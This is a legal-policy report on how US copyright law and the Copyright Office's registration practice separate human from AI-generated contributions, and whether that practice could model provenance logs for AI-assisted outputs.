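# Recording the human contribution to AI-assisted works: US copyright registration as a model for provenance logs

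## Copyright registration, provenance records and the question that connects them

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying, adaptation, distribution and public performance or display of a creative work. In the United States, it covers only what a human authored. Guidance that the US Copyright Office issued in March 2023 therefore requires anyone registering a work with more than a trivial amount of material generated by artificial intelligence (AI) to disclose that material, exclude it from the claim and briefly state what the human author contributed. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations under this guidance for works that combine human and AI-generated material.

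A newspaper, company or public agency that uses AI may need records showing which people's decisions lay behind something the AI produced. Copyright registration is a working public system in which people declare, in writing and at some legal risk, what a human contributed to a work and what a machine did. Whether it could serve as a model for these organisations' records depends on how registration works and on what copyright law means by an author.

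### Copyright and registration

Copyright arises without paperwork. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, a work qualifies if a human author created it independently, with at least minimal creativity, and fixed it, meaning captured it in a medium stable enough for others to perceive or copy it for more than a short time. A poem has copyright from the moment the poet types it into a file, but an improvised speech that nobody writes down or records has none under federal law. Copyright protects expression, such as the words of a text or the lines of a drawing, but not ideas, procedures, methods or discoveries.

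Registration is a separate, voluntary step. The applicant sends the Office a completed form, a nonrefundable fee and a copy of the work, called the deposit. If the Office accepts the claim, it issues a certificate and creates a public record of the work's title, author and year of creation, the copyright owner's name and address, and whether the work includes preexisting material. The Office has overseen registration since 1870 and receives roughly half a million applications a year, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023).

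Owners register for the legal advantages of the certificate. They have property rights without registration, according to a federal appeals court quoted in the *Compendium*, the U.S. Copyright Office's manual of its practices. But the owner of a US work cannot file an infringement suit until the Office has registered the work or refused to. An owner who registers before the infringement begins, or within three months of first publication, can also claim attorneys' fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss.

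If a work is registered before publication or within five years after it, the certificate also counts as prima facie evidence, so a court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are true until the other side shows otherwise. An applicant who states on the form that she wrote the text of a book therefore gains a presumption that she did, although the Office ordinarily receives only her application and the finished book, and no record of the writing.

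### How copyright came to require a human author

The leading case on authorship concerns a portrait of Oscar Wilde that the photographer Napoleon Sarony took at his New York studio in about January 1882. A lithographic company reproduced the portrait, and a trial court awarded Sarony $600 for the printing plates and 85,000 copies, plus $10 for copies still in the company's possession. The Constitution allows Congress to protect the writings of "authors", and the company argued on appeal that a photograph has no author because it mechanically reproduces the features of whatever is in front of the lens.

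The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1884 in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*. The justices defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and relied on the trial court's list of what Sarony had done. He had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The picture therefore gave visible form to his own mental conception. The justices declined to decide whether an ordinary photograph, made without such choices, would qualify.

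The U.S. Supreme Court also concluded that proof of the author's originality, thought and conception matters much more in a copyright dispute than in a patent case. A patent applicant had to establish novelty and invention before the Commissioner of Patents granted anything. Copyright at that time involved no prior examination, and the claimant only had to deposit two copies with the author's name and the title page.

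The justices drew support from *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English decision of August 1883 about which of several humans was the author of a photograph. The owners of a London photographic business had arranged to photograph the Australian cricket team, sent an employee to take the picture, and registered themselves as its authors. The English court held that the man who took the negative was the author, and the owners lost because they had registered the wrong names. One judge described the author as the person who is, as nearly as anyone can be, the cause of the picture. US law today would generally favour the owners, because it treats an employee's work as a "work made for hire" whose legal author is the employer.

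The question arose again in the 1960s with computers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965) records an earlier application for a musical composition created by computer and, in that year, claims in an abstract drawing and various compilations. The examiners recognized that they could not refuse a work merely because a computer was used to make it. A manuscript written on a typewriter, which is also a machine, can still be copyrighted. The examiners considered whether a human had authored the work with the computer as an instrument, or whether a machine had conceived and executed it.

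The same examiners warned that in many cases the application might not reflect the true authorship, and the Office would register works it would have refused had it known the facts. They had little capacity to investigate, since the division registered almost 294,000 works that year with 63 budgeted positions, or about 4,700 per position.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, put a fuller version of the examiners' question in that year's report to the Librarian of Congress. The U.S. Copyright Office still uses it in *Copyrightable Authorship* (2021), a chapter of the current *Compendium*. This version asks whether the work is "basically one of human authorship" or whether a machine conceived and executed its "traditional elements of authorship", such as literary, artistic or musical expression, selection and arrangement. Because it breaks authorship into elements, it suits works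 in which a person supplied some elements and a machine supplied others.

Later editions of the manual kept the rule and added examples. In 1973 the U.S. Copyright Office said it would not register material that did not owe its origin to a human agent, and in 1984 it said that the word "authorship" implies a human origin. The Office's current examples of works it will not register include a photograph taken by a monkey, a mural painted by an elephant, driftwood shaped by the ocean, and a song whose application names the Holy Spirit as author.

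In 1997, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered a similar claim about a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. It held that copyright could cover the human selection and arrangement of the revelations but not the divine messages themselves. The Office now takes the same approach to works that mix human and AI material, limiting the claim to the human contribution.

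The Office was slow to extend the manual to AI. When it updated the manual's third edition in January 2021, it acknowledged that creative uses of AI raised important questions but had no plans to address them in the text, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Updates to Third Edition of Compendium of Practices* (2021). An applicant had already sought, in 2018, to register an image "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine", and the Office refused because it found no human contribution. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that copyright requires a human author, a decision that the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) counted among its major wins. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026 (Dalton, Messick and Kilduff, *Human Authorship Is Still Central To Copyright Eligibility*, 2026).

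The present test for works that mix human and machine material is whether a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

### Generative AI, provenance logs and traceability

Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound using patterns learned from large amounts of human work. The user typically types an instruction, called a prompt, and the system returns an output. The U.S. Copyright Office compares a prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the user chooses the subject and style, while the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

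The finished poem may show no sign of this division of labour. A provenance log is kept while a work or output is being produced, and it records which people and systems did what to it and when. For a newspaper article, the log might show that a reporter prompted a language model for a first draft and rewrote three of its paragraphs, and that an editor kept the model's headline and approved publication at noon. Some organisations keep such logs in their own files. Other logs travel with the file they describe. One example is the C2PA manifest, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

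Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the human decisions that led to it and to the people who made them. Even a very detailed log can fail to provide it. A complete list of software operations can show which model ran and at what second without showing who chose to run it, who accepted the result or whether anyone read it first.

Suppose a housing agency uses an AI system to draft letters about unpaid rent, and one letter gives the wrong sum. The tenant wants to know who is responsible for the letter and can withdraw it. The agency is the deployer (the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use). To find other letters with the same fault, it has to learn whether the error came from its payment data, a standing prompt that an official wrote months ago, the model, or a clerk who altered the figure. People who read the agency's published statements also have an interest,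 because their trust depends partly on whether someone checked the text. The name of a responsible official may be enough for the tenant, but the agency needs much more detail, including decisions that weren't made with this letter in mind.

### Why registration looks like a candidate model

Registration already involves several things that a traceability rule would need. Applicants separate human from machine material, and the U.S. Copyright Office enforces the distinction. In February 2023, it concluded that a graphic novel with human-written text and AI-generated pictures was copyrightable as a work, but that the individual pictures were not protected. Applicants must also name an author, and the Office tells them not to list an AI system, or the company behind it, simply because they used it. Responsibility for the claim therefore stays with a person or a legal entity.

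The Copyright Office may cancel a registration if it learns that the applicant left out essential information. A court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the claim had it known the truth. The Office also offers a public search system, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Updated Version of Copyright Registration and Recordations Bulk Dataset* (2026) describes a download that lets researchers analyse nearly all of its digital registrations.

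Some of these attractions are weaker than they first appear. The named author may be an employer, as with works made for hire, and the law also recognises anonymous and pseudonymous works. Applicants register voluntarily because they want the right to sue and the remedies that go with it. A deployer gains no comparable right by recording its decisions, and may expect that recording them candidly will help the people who sue it.

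The larger difficulty is that copyright depends on who determined the expression of a work, whereas traceability depends on who made the decisions that led to an output and who answers for them. The user who requested the Shakespearean poem is not the author of its lines, but if the poem libelled someone, that person would want to know who requested it and who chose to publish it. Conversely, an illustrator who substantially redraws the AI-generated pictures in a medical leaflet may own copyright in the changes but have had no say over the dose printed beside them. When an output does harm, the choices that matter most are often those of data, system, method and whether to publish at all, and copyright in the output does not depend on who made them.

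### Five questions for a traceability record

A record makes an output traceable to the extent that a reader can use it to answer five questions.

1. Who decided? The answer should lead to a person, or to a role that a known person held at the time. The name of a company or a model is not enough.
2. What did they decide? Writing a prompt, choosing among drafts, changing a figure and approving a release are different acts, and people may answer for them differently.
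3. Which part of the output did the decision affect? One person may have written a paragraph while another set an instruction that shaped every page.
4. What evidence supports the entry? It may rest on someone's word, on saved drafts, or on data that software captured at the time.
5. Who can check it? An entry that only its writer can inspect gives outsiders little reason to rely on it.

The Wilde portrait shows how much the answers can vary for a single work. The notice printed on each copy read "Copyright, 1882, by N. Sarony". It told a buyer a name, a date and that someone claimed copyright, which partly answers the first question and none of the others. The trial record covered all five. It identified Sarony as the person who made the choices, listed them, and attributed the whole picture to them. The findings rested on proof in court, where the lithographic company had good reason to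 contest them, and they went before the Supreme Court on appeal. But producing that record took a lawsuit. A registration today contains more than Sarony's notice and far less than his trial record: a name, a short statement of what the author created, a disclaimer of any appreciable AI-generated material, and a copy of the finished work.

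## What counts as a human contribution under US copyright law

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) explains which human contributions to an AI-assisted work count as authorship. The test is whether a person determined enough of the work's expressive elements. The report applies this test to prompts, to a person's own work fed into an AI system, and to the editing and arrangement of the system's output. A person who chooses an image's subject, style and final version can still fail the test.

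### Ideas, expression and delegated work

The test depends on the distinction between unprotected ideas and protected expression. Someone who paints an elephant at sunset can stop others from copying her elephant's pose, colouring and place on the canvas, but not from painting their own elephants at sunset. In 1989 the Supreme Court described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". It held that an artist who had designed and executed a sculpture conceived by a nonprofit was an author.

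Courts have often had to decide whether someone who gives directions is an author of what another person makes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief about an AI-generated image, gives several examples. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, but wrote none of the code, was not its author. Neither was a home builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But a man who assembled a series of maps and told a printing firm in specific detail how to combine them could be the author of the result, because the printer did not change the substance of his expression. A person can therefore remain the author of a work that someone else makes if he delegates only what the court in the map case called "rote or mechanical transcription".

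Hard work, even months of it, does not make up for a lack of expression. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the theory that "sweat of the brow" could earn copyright. It added that the law requires very little creativity, so a few quick choices can be enough.

The U.S. Copyright Office regards some uses of AI as assistance that leaves a person's copyright intact. For example, a film editor may use it to remove a crowd from a scene, or a novelist may ask a chatbot for an outline, consult it and write the book herself. The Office bases this distinction on how someone uses a system rather than the type of system, so the same image generator can be a tool in one project and a substitute for the artist in another.

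### What prompts leave undecided

A prompt can itself be copyrightable if it is creative enough. But the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, given the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

To illustrate the point, the U.S. Copyright Office prompted Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also listed terms for weather, lighting, focus and framing, and called for highly detailed wood. The resulting image included the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. The Office had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or facial expression, or any clothes beneath the robe, so the system filled in these details. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When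 the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat in the new image looked much different.

Midjourney, a popular image generator, can return different images for the same prompt because it starts each one from a different field of random visual noise, like television static. Users can fix the starting noise by setting a number called a seed, and the same prompt will then return nearly the same image. Some systems also rewrite a prompt before acting on it. ChatGPT did this for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3, so the words the image model received were no longer the user's own.

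Commenters disagreed about whether a detailed prompt could make the user an author of the output. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to have co-written it. Most commenters agreed that prompts as simple as that don't make the user an author. But law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. The Office accepted that a very detailed prompt could contain expressive elements, but objected that the prompt did not control how the system turned those elements into an output.

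### Repeated prompting and the choice of a result

Users rarely stop at one prompt. They may change a few words and look at the new result hundreds of times. One group of publishers told the Office that this is no different from an artist dabbing paint on a canvas until it matches her vision. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until an attractive number comes up.

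The U.S. Copyright Office sided with the Guild. It compared revising a prompt to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. This claim about how a tool works identifies the flaw in the painting analogy. A painter can add a dab without changing the rest of the canvas, but a user who resubmits a prompt to a system that starts afresh may lose everything she liked about the last image.

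Some commenters argued that a user becomes the author of an output by accepting it as her own. The idea comes from a 1951 decision about mezzotint engravings of old paintings, in which the judges remarked that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental variation and copyright it. Unlike the user of an image generator, however, the copyist made the mark. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the example of a shopper who goes into a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and chooses one that fits, but has not painted it. The Office agreed that selecting a single output is not authorship.

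The Copyright Office also had to explain why Jackson Pollock, who could not control exactly where his paint landed, was an author. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and he carried out those choices with his own body. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running cannot know when an animal will appear, but she chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure. The Office therefore allows a good deal of chance in a work, as long as a person is principally responsible for carrying out the idea.

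### Human work that remains visible in the output

A person who gives an AI system her own drawing has a stronger claim to copyright than one who describes a drawing in words. In March 2023 the Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an image by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a mask with rosebuds and leaves by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt about a young cyborg woman. The output was a realistic, three-dimensional picture that kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and the shape of the four leaves.

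Kashtanova disclaimed the rest, including the realistic rendering and the shadows. The U.S. Copyright Office limited the registration to human pictorial authorship that was unaltered, clearly perceptible in the deposit and separable from the AI-generated material. Someone who copied only the lighting would not have copied anything the registration covers.

The Office's Review Board, which hears final appeals within the agency, refused to register an image called *Suryast* in December 2023. The applicant had used an AI application to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph he had taken. Like Kashtanova, he had supplied original work, but the Board found that his photograph was not clearly visible in the result and that he had too little control over how the application generated it. Under both decisions, the finished image is important evidence of the human contribution.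 An examiner can compare Kashtanova's drawing with the output to see what remains of it, but can't do the same with a prompt that mentions only "cinematic lighting".

### Modification, selection and arrangement

People can also contribute authorship by editing an AI-generated image or text. If the edits are creative enough, copyright covers them but not the AI-generated material.

The harder cases involve editing tools that use AI. The U.S. Copyright Office reproduced a demonstration by Midjourney in which a user generates lithographs of a meadow trail, picks one, marks part of it with a freehand tool and prompts the system to put a stream there. The user can then repeat the process in another area. The Office said that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a person control the selection and placement of individual creative elements, and that whether the result qualifies depends on the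 case. In the demonstration, the user controls where the stream goes and what stays unchanged around it, but the stream still comes from a prompt and the system determines what its water looks like.

Selecting and arranging material can count as a human contribution even when the person made none of the material. The arrangement of pictures and text in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel that the Copyright Office considered in February 2023, qualified. Choosing one image from four does not qualify, and the Office generally considers a combination of only two or three elements too slight. A larger human work remains copyrightable when it includes AI-generated parts. For example, a film with AI-generated background art is copyrightable as a film, although the art may not be copyrightable separately.

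### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided

The courts have so far settled only the case in which nobody claims to be the human author. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image generated by an AI system he had built, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Stanford's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). On 18 March 2025, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register the image.

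The judges relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that make sense only if authors are human. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a registration application must state the author's nationality or domicile. The court concluded that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

Thaler said he had played no role in using the system to generate the image, so the courts had no human contribution to assess. The decision therefore does not establish how much a person must contribute. In *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, the law firm Munck Wilson calls this a gap and expects a case in Colorado to address it. The Supreme Court later declined to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the decision in force but did not fill the gap, because declining a case is not a ruling on its merits.

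### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

The Colorado case concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that Jason Allen made with Midjourney in 2022. It won the Colorado State Fair's art contest, according to NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. Allen applied to register it on 21 September 2022, named himself as sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner learned from national press coverage of the contest that Allen had used Midjourney, and asked him how he had used it.

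Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He chose one, asked for variations, and continued until he reached an image he found acceptable. He then enlarged it with Midjourney's software, used Photoshop to correct flaws and adjust cosmetic details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

Allen would not disclose his prompts. His lawyers said that doing so could make the work seem less impressive, like explaining a magic trick. He described the prompts only in general terms, saying they covered the overall subject, type of scene, genre, tone, use of colour, composition, degree of realism, and style or era. The Office therefore knew roughly how many prompts he had given but not their wording.

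The examiner thought that Allen had added some new creative authorship after Midjourney produced the image, and offered to consider registering that contribution if he disclaimed the AI-generated material. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022. It refused again on reconsideration in June and September 2023, according to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer. In the final refusal, the Office was more guarded about the edits, but said that Allen could file a new application explaining why they amounted to authorship. Allen sued in September 2024.

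#### The comparison with photography

Allen asked the court in August 2025 to overturn the refusal. In a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), his motion stressed that the standard for originality is low and that nobody could call the image "garden variety", since it had won a state competition. He also relied on the Oscar Wilde portrait, arguing that if a photographer can be the author of a picture that a machine records, an artist need not physically form the image, and a machine's involvement makes no difference. He added that copyright has long protected lucky accidents, including photographs whose timing depended largely on chance.

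The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that it objected because most of the image's creativity was not Allen's, and that it had never questioned whether the image was creative. It agreed that authors may use machines, but argued that nothing in Allen's description of his prompts was equivalent to the way Sarony had staged the portrait.

The comparison with Sarony is closer than the government acknowledges. Allen's list includes composition, tone and colour, and Sarony made much the same kinds of choices. But when Sarony arranged a drapery, that drapery appeared in the photograph, whereas an instruction about "style/era" does not determine any particular garment. Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the light sources. His actual prompts might have been more precise than his summary of them, but he withheld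 them, although they were the best evidence for his position.

The government also argued that photographers do not own everything their cameras capture. It cited a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church, in which the court held that copyright did not protect the pose, the clothing or the church. This is an effective reply to Allen's claim over the whole image, but less effective as an argument that he contributed nothing through his prompts, since the photographer still kept copyright in the elements that reflected his own choices.

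#### The evidence about Midjourney

The U.S. Copyright Office used Midjourney's documentation and examples from the record to show how loosely prompts controlled the system's output. According to the documentation, a request for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake, and the system would randomise anything the user left out. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four images in which several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green ceramic owls with different shapes, shades and eyes.

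The government concluded that Allen had supplied ideas and approved a result, noting his own statement that he had "refined this idea over 600 times". On adoption, it read the mezzotint decision as protecting a person's own accidental expression, but not expression from another source. Allen had made a similar concession, that picking up one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief in support of Allen on 3 September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. But in comments to the Office in 2023, Lee wrote that a simple prompt of one or two words was unlikely to meet the minimum standard for copyright in the output.

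The case is before Judge William J. Martinez (Law360, *Allen v. Perlmutter*). McBrayer reported that briefing was complete and expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and there seems to have been no ruling by early December.

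The court's decision may settle less than either side would like. The government argues that the court should ask only whether the Office acted unlawfully or unreasonably on the record it had, and should defer to the Office's findings of fact. If the judge agrees, a government victory might mean only that the Office reached a reasonable view of how Midjourney worked in 2022. The government also contends that if Allen wins, the court can send his application back for reconsideration but cannot order the Office to register the image.

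### Does the argument rest on unpredictability?

The U.S. Copyright Office says in its report that the issue is the degree of human control, not the predictability of the outcome. The Office often supports its view of prompts by pointing out that the same words produce different images, but unpredictability cannot be the whole argument. A user who fixes the seed and gets practically the same cat every time can predict the image, yet she still has not chosen the cat's breed or expression. Pollock was the author of his paintings even though he could not predict every splash.

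Variation is better understood as evidence about where an element came from. If the prompt stays the same and the shape of the pitcher changes, the prompt did not determine the shape. Consistency is weaker evidence that the prompt did determine an element. If every pitcher had brown eyes, the user might have asked for them, or the system might tend to produce them.

The Copyright Office's conclusion about prompts needs both a legal premise, that copyright does not protect ideas, and a factual one, that the system and not the user determines how the ideas are expressed. Better technology can change only the factual premise. The legal premise explains why a person who asks for a green owl pitcher has no claim to all green owl pitchers. It is not enough by itself, because a prompt can also contain expression. If a poet pastes her own poem into a prompt and asks a system to correct the spelling,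 the lines in the output are still hers.

The U.S. Copyright Office said that it might reach a different conclusion if systems gave users so much control that the machine's contribution became rote or mechanical. It also noted that progress could instead reduce users' control, through systems that automatically rewrite and improve prompts.

In a footnote to its brief in Allen's case, the U.S. Copyright Office set aside image models released in early 2025 that offer some ability to edit a picture step by step in plain English. The Office said that nothing in the record indicated that Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject the entire image. The argument about re-rolling dice is much weaker when a user can say "move the lamp to the left" and keep everything else. Someone who gives fifty such instructions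 may have determined the arrangement of a room, although the system still generated details such as how light falls on the lampshade.

Critics think the Office had already gone too far. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) argues that the Office states its conclusion on prompts too broadly. In the Office's view, someone who hires a human artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contributions in a way that an AI user cannot. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance* objects that the Office does not clearly explain why an AI user with enough influence over the final result cannot also be seen as overseeing and directing it.

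The objection has some merit, but oversight alone did not make the home builder an author of his floor plan. The user would have to show that her directions determined particular elements of the output. Sookman's complaint seems stronger. The Office says that every work needs its own analysis, yet it also offers a general conclusion about prompts, which discourages examiners from asking what an unusually precise prompt determined. The Office's categories also depend on the boundary between prompting an image and modifying one, which will become harder to find as editing by conversation improves.

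### A threshold without a number

Authorship does not depend on the number of prompts, hours or edits. A photographer can qualify by composing a single picture, while the Copyright Office gave Allen no credit for writing as many as 624 prompts. If anything, it took the number as a sign that he did not control the system and had to keep trying.

Courts and officials in other countries have given more weight to the number of prompts or attempts. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a 2023 decision in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised the user of an image generator as an author, citing his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. Japanese guidelines list the number of attempts among the relevant factors. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reported on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character that someone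 created with seven prompts. Under the US Office's approach, the number of prompts would not decide the matter. An examiner would want to know which features of the character the prompts determined.

US copyright law doesn't require a minimum percentage of human material. A work can contain a large amount of AI-generated content and still be registered, but the copyright covers only the human part. The closest thing to a numerical rule is that the Copyright Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

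Because the law sets no numerical threshold for human contribution, a provenance log entry stating that a designer spent nine hours on an image and entered 300 prompts would not establish that she was its author. It would be far more useful to record that she drew the figure, placed the window behind it and left the colours to the system, as long as someone could check this against the drawing and the finished image.

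## What an applicant must disclose and what the register records

An applicant can often meet the disclosure duty in the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance just by ticking one box for the human contribution and another for the AI-generated material. In a June 2023 webinar, transcribed in *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023), two of the Office's registration officials, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, completed the form for a series of invented works.

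The 2023 guidance still seems to be the current rule. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee that further guidance on disclaimers would follow later in 2026 (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026), but none seems to have appeared by early December. The Office's latest notice, *eCO Updates Effective January 5* (2026), deals with old draft applications and a file format that the Office will stop accepting.

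### An old rule applied to AI

The duty to disclose is older than generative AI. Applicants have long had to identify four kinds of material that a new registration does not cover: material that is already published, already registered, in the public domain, or owned by another party. Bertin showed the webinar audience a decades-old form that asked about earlier publication and registration. The Office treats AI-generated material as a fifth kind.

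A participant at one of the Office's listening sessions suggested a special form for works containing AI-generated material. The Office thought the existing form was adequate, and it expects no more detail about this material than about anything else an applicant excludes. The webinar gave the example of version 3.0 of a computer program, which reused published code from versions 1.0 and 2.0. The applicant has to exclude the old code but need not say which versions it came from or where it appears in the new program.

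The analogy with old code has a weakness. Anyone can find the reused code in version 3.0 by comparing it with earlier published versions. An AI-generated paragraph in a novel usually has no published predecessor, so a reader can't find it by comparison and must rely on the author to say where it is.

### The form, field by field

Applicants with AI-generated material to exclude must use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no field for this. One of those forms, the Single Application, is available only if one individual created everything in the work. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026), the Office has dropped a plan to abolish the Single Application but will not build that form into its new registration system.

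The applicant first names the author, who cannot be an AI system. Before the guidance, some applicants listed an AI system as author or co-author. Others did not disclose AI use on the form but mentioned an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgments.

In the "Author Created" field, the applicant describes what that author contributed. The field offers boxes such as "text" and "2D artwork", and a space called "Other" for a description in the applicant's own words. If the human contribution includes combining material, the U.S. Copyright Office suggests claiming the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the author's own content and the AI-generated content.

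The next two fields share a screen called "Limitation of Claim". Under "Material Excluded", the applicant disclaims the AI-generated material. Under "New Material Included", she states what the registration should cover, which often repeats what she entered under "Author Created". The system returns an error message if she completes only one of these fields, so she cannot disclaim material without also stating what she claims.

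Applicants can use the "Note to CO" field (CO stands for Copyright Office) to explain anything that does not fit elsewhere. An applicant who is unsure how to complete the form can simply state that the work contains AI-generated material. An examiner will then contact her and may conclude that she has nothing to disclaim.

The applicant must still deposit the complete work, including the parts she has excluded. In one of the webinar's examples, an illustrator named Peter draws the pictures for a children's book and has AI write the text. He submits the whole book, but the registration covers only his pictures.

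### When AI-generated material is appreciable

An applicant decides whether AI-generated material needs a disclaimer by asking whether it would be copyrightable on its own if a person had made it. If it would, the material is appreciable and she must disclose it. Otherwise, it is de minimis and she can leave it out of the application.

The standard comes from *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, the 1991 Supreme Court decision that rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory. A publisher had copied listings from a rival's telephone directory. The Court held that an alphabetical list of subscribers' names, towns and telephone numbers lacked even the minimal creativity that copyright requires.

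Bertin illustrated the test with a picture of a car, a deer and a forest. If he had created the car and the deer and AI had generated the forest, he would have to disclose the forest, because it would be copyrightable if a human had made it. If he had created all three and used AI only to sharpen the image or turn the background from green to blue, he would not have to disclose anything.

The Office applied the same reasoning to other kinds of work. Television producers who use AI to blur faces and licence plates need not disclose it. The same is true of a film editor who removes mud from a costume in one frame and has AI repeat the edit in others. A record company can use AI to isolate Elvis Presley's voice on an old recording and convert the sound from mono to stereo without disclosing it. But a director who uses AI to recreate the New York skyline and produce special effects must disclaim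 that material.

Audience members wanted a firmer boundary, and one asked exactly what share of a work counts as appreciable. Kasunic replied that there was no numerical rule for words, pixels or musical notes, and that the test concerns quality as well as quantity. He said applicants can ignore some material, including names, titles, short phrases and a storyline so general that it is only an idea. He would not say how detailed a storyline must be to count as expression, noting that Judge Learned Hand thought nobody could ever draw that line.

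Since *Feist* requires so little creativity, an applicant will probably have to disclose most AI-written passages of more than trivial length. But the test does not depend on how much work the AI did or how important the result is. A publisher need not disclose that AI corrected the spelling throughout a textbook, formatted it and generated its table of contents. If an AI system changed a single digit in the dose on a medical leaflet, that change would also be de minimis. This is sensible in copyright law, because nobody should own a number, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which AI contributions a hospital should record.

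Kasunic advised authors to register their own work before they combine it with AI-generated material or use AI to change it. He said this gives the "cleanest" claim and removes any need for disclosure. In another example, Yuki Hiroshi writes a memoir in Japanese and uses AI to translate it into English. She should register the Japanese text, because the translation has no human author. Anyone who unlawfully copies the translation infringes her copyright in the original.

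This is sound advice for Hiroshi, but it means the register can hold an accurate entry for her memoir without showing that AI produced every sentence her American readers see. The same applies to a photographer who registers an original photograph and publishes only a version that AI has substantially altered.

### Four works and the entries they produce

Four of the webinar's examples show what an applicant would enter after using AI in different ways.

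| Work | Author Created | Material Excluded | New Material Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter book with human text and AI illustrations | Text | 2D artwork, or "artwork generated by AI" | Text |
| Rhyming children's book with a few AI couplets | Text and artwork | Text, or "some text generated by AI" | Text and artwork |
| Novel with AI text that the author partly revised | Text, plus "revisions and modifications to AI generated text" | Text, or "some text generated by AI" | Text, plus a brief description of the revisions |
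| Novel for which the author used AI only to brainstorm | Text | Blank | Blank |

Caitlyn wrote the story for the chapter book and had AI generate all the pictures. This is the easiest case because the division between human and AI work follows the division between text and artwork. Anyone who knows that she excluded the artwork knows which parts of the book she does not claim.

Faiyaz wrote a children's book in rhyming couplets and drew the pictures himself. He got stuck six or seven times, and each time he had AI supply two lines to rhyme with his own. He has to disclaim the AI-generated lines, about 12 or 14 in all. The Copyright Office did not say whether he would have to disclaim a single couplet, which might be short enough to count as de minimis.

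The novel in the third example is a series of letters, emails and other messages between a human and an AI. Its author, Garrett, wrote the human's messages and used AI to generate the AI's. He revised some of the AI's messages and left whole sentences and paragraphs of others unchanged. He can claim his revisions but must disclaim the AI-generated text he did not revise.

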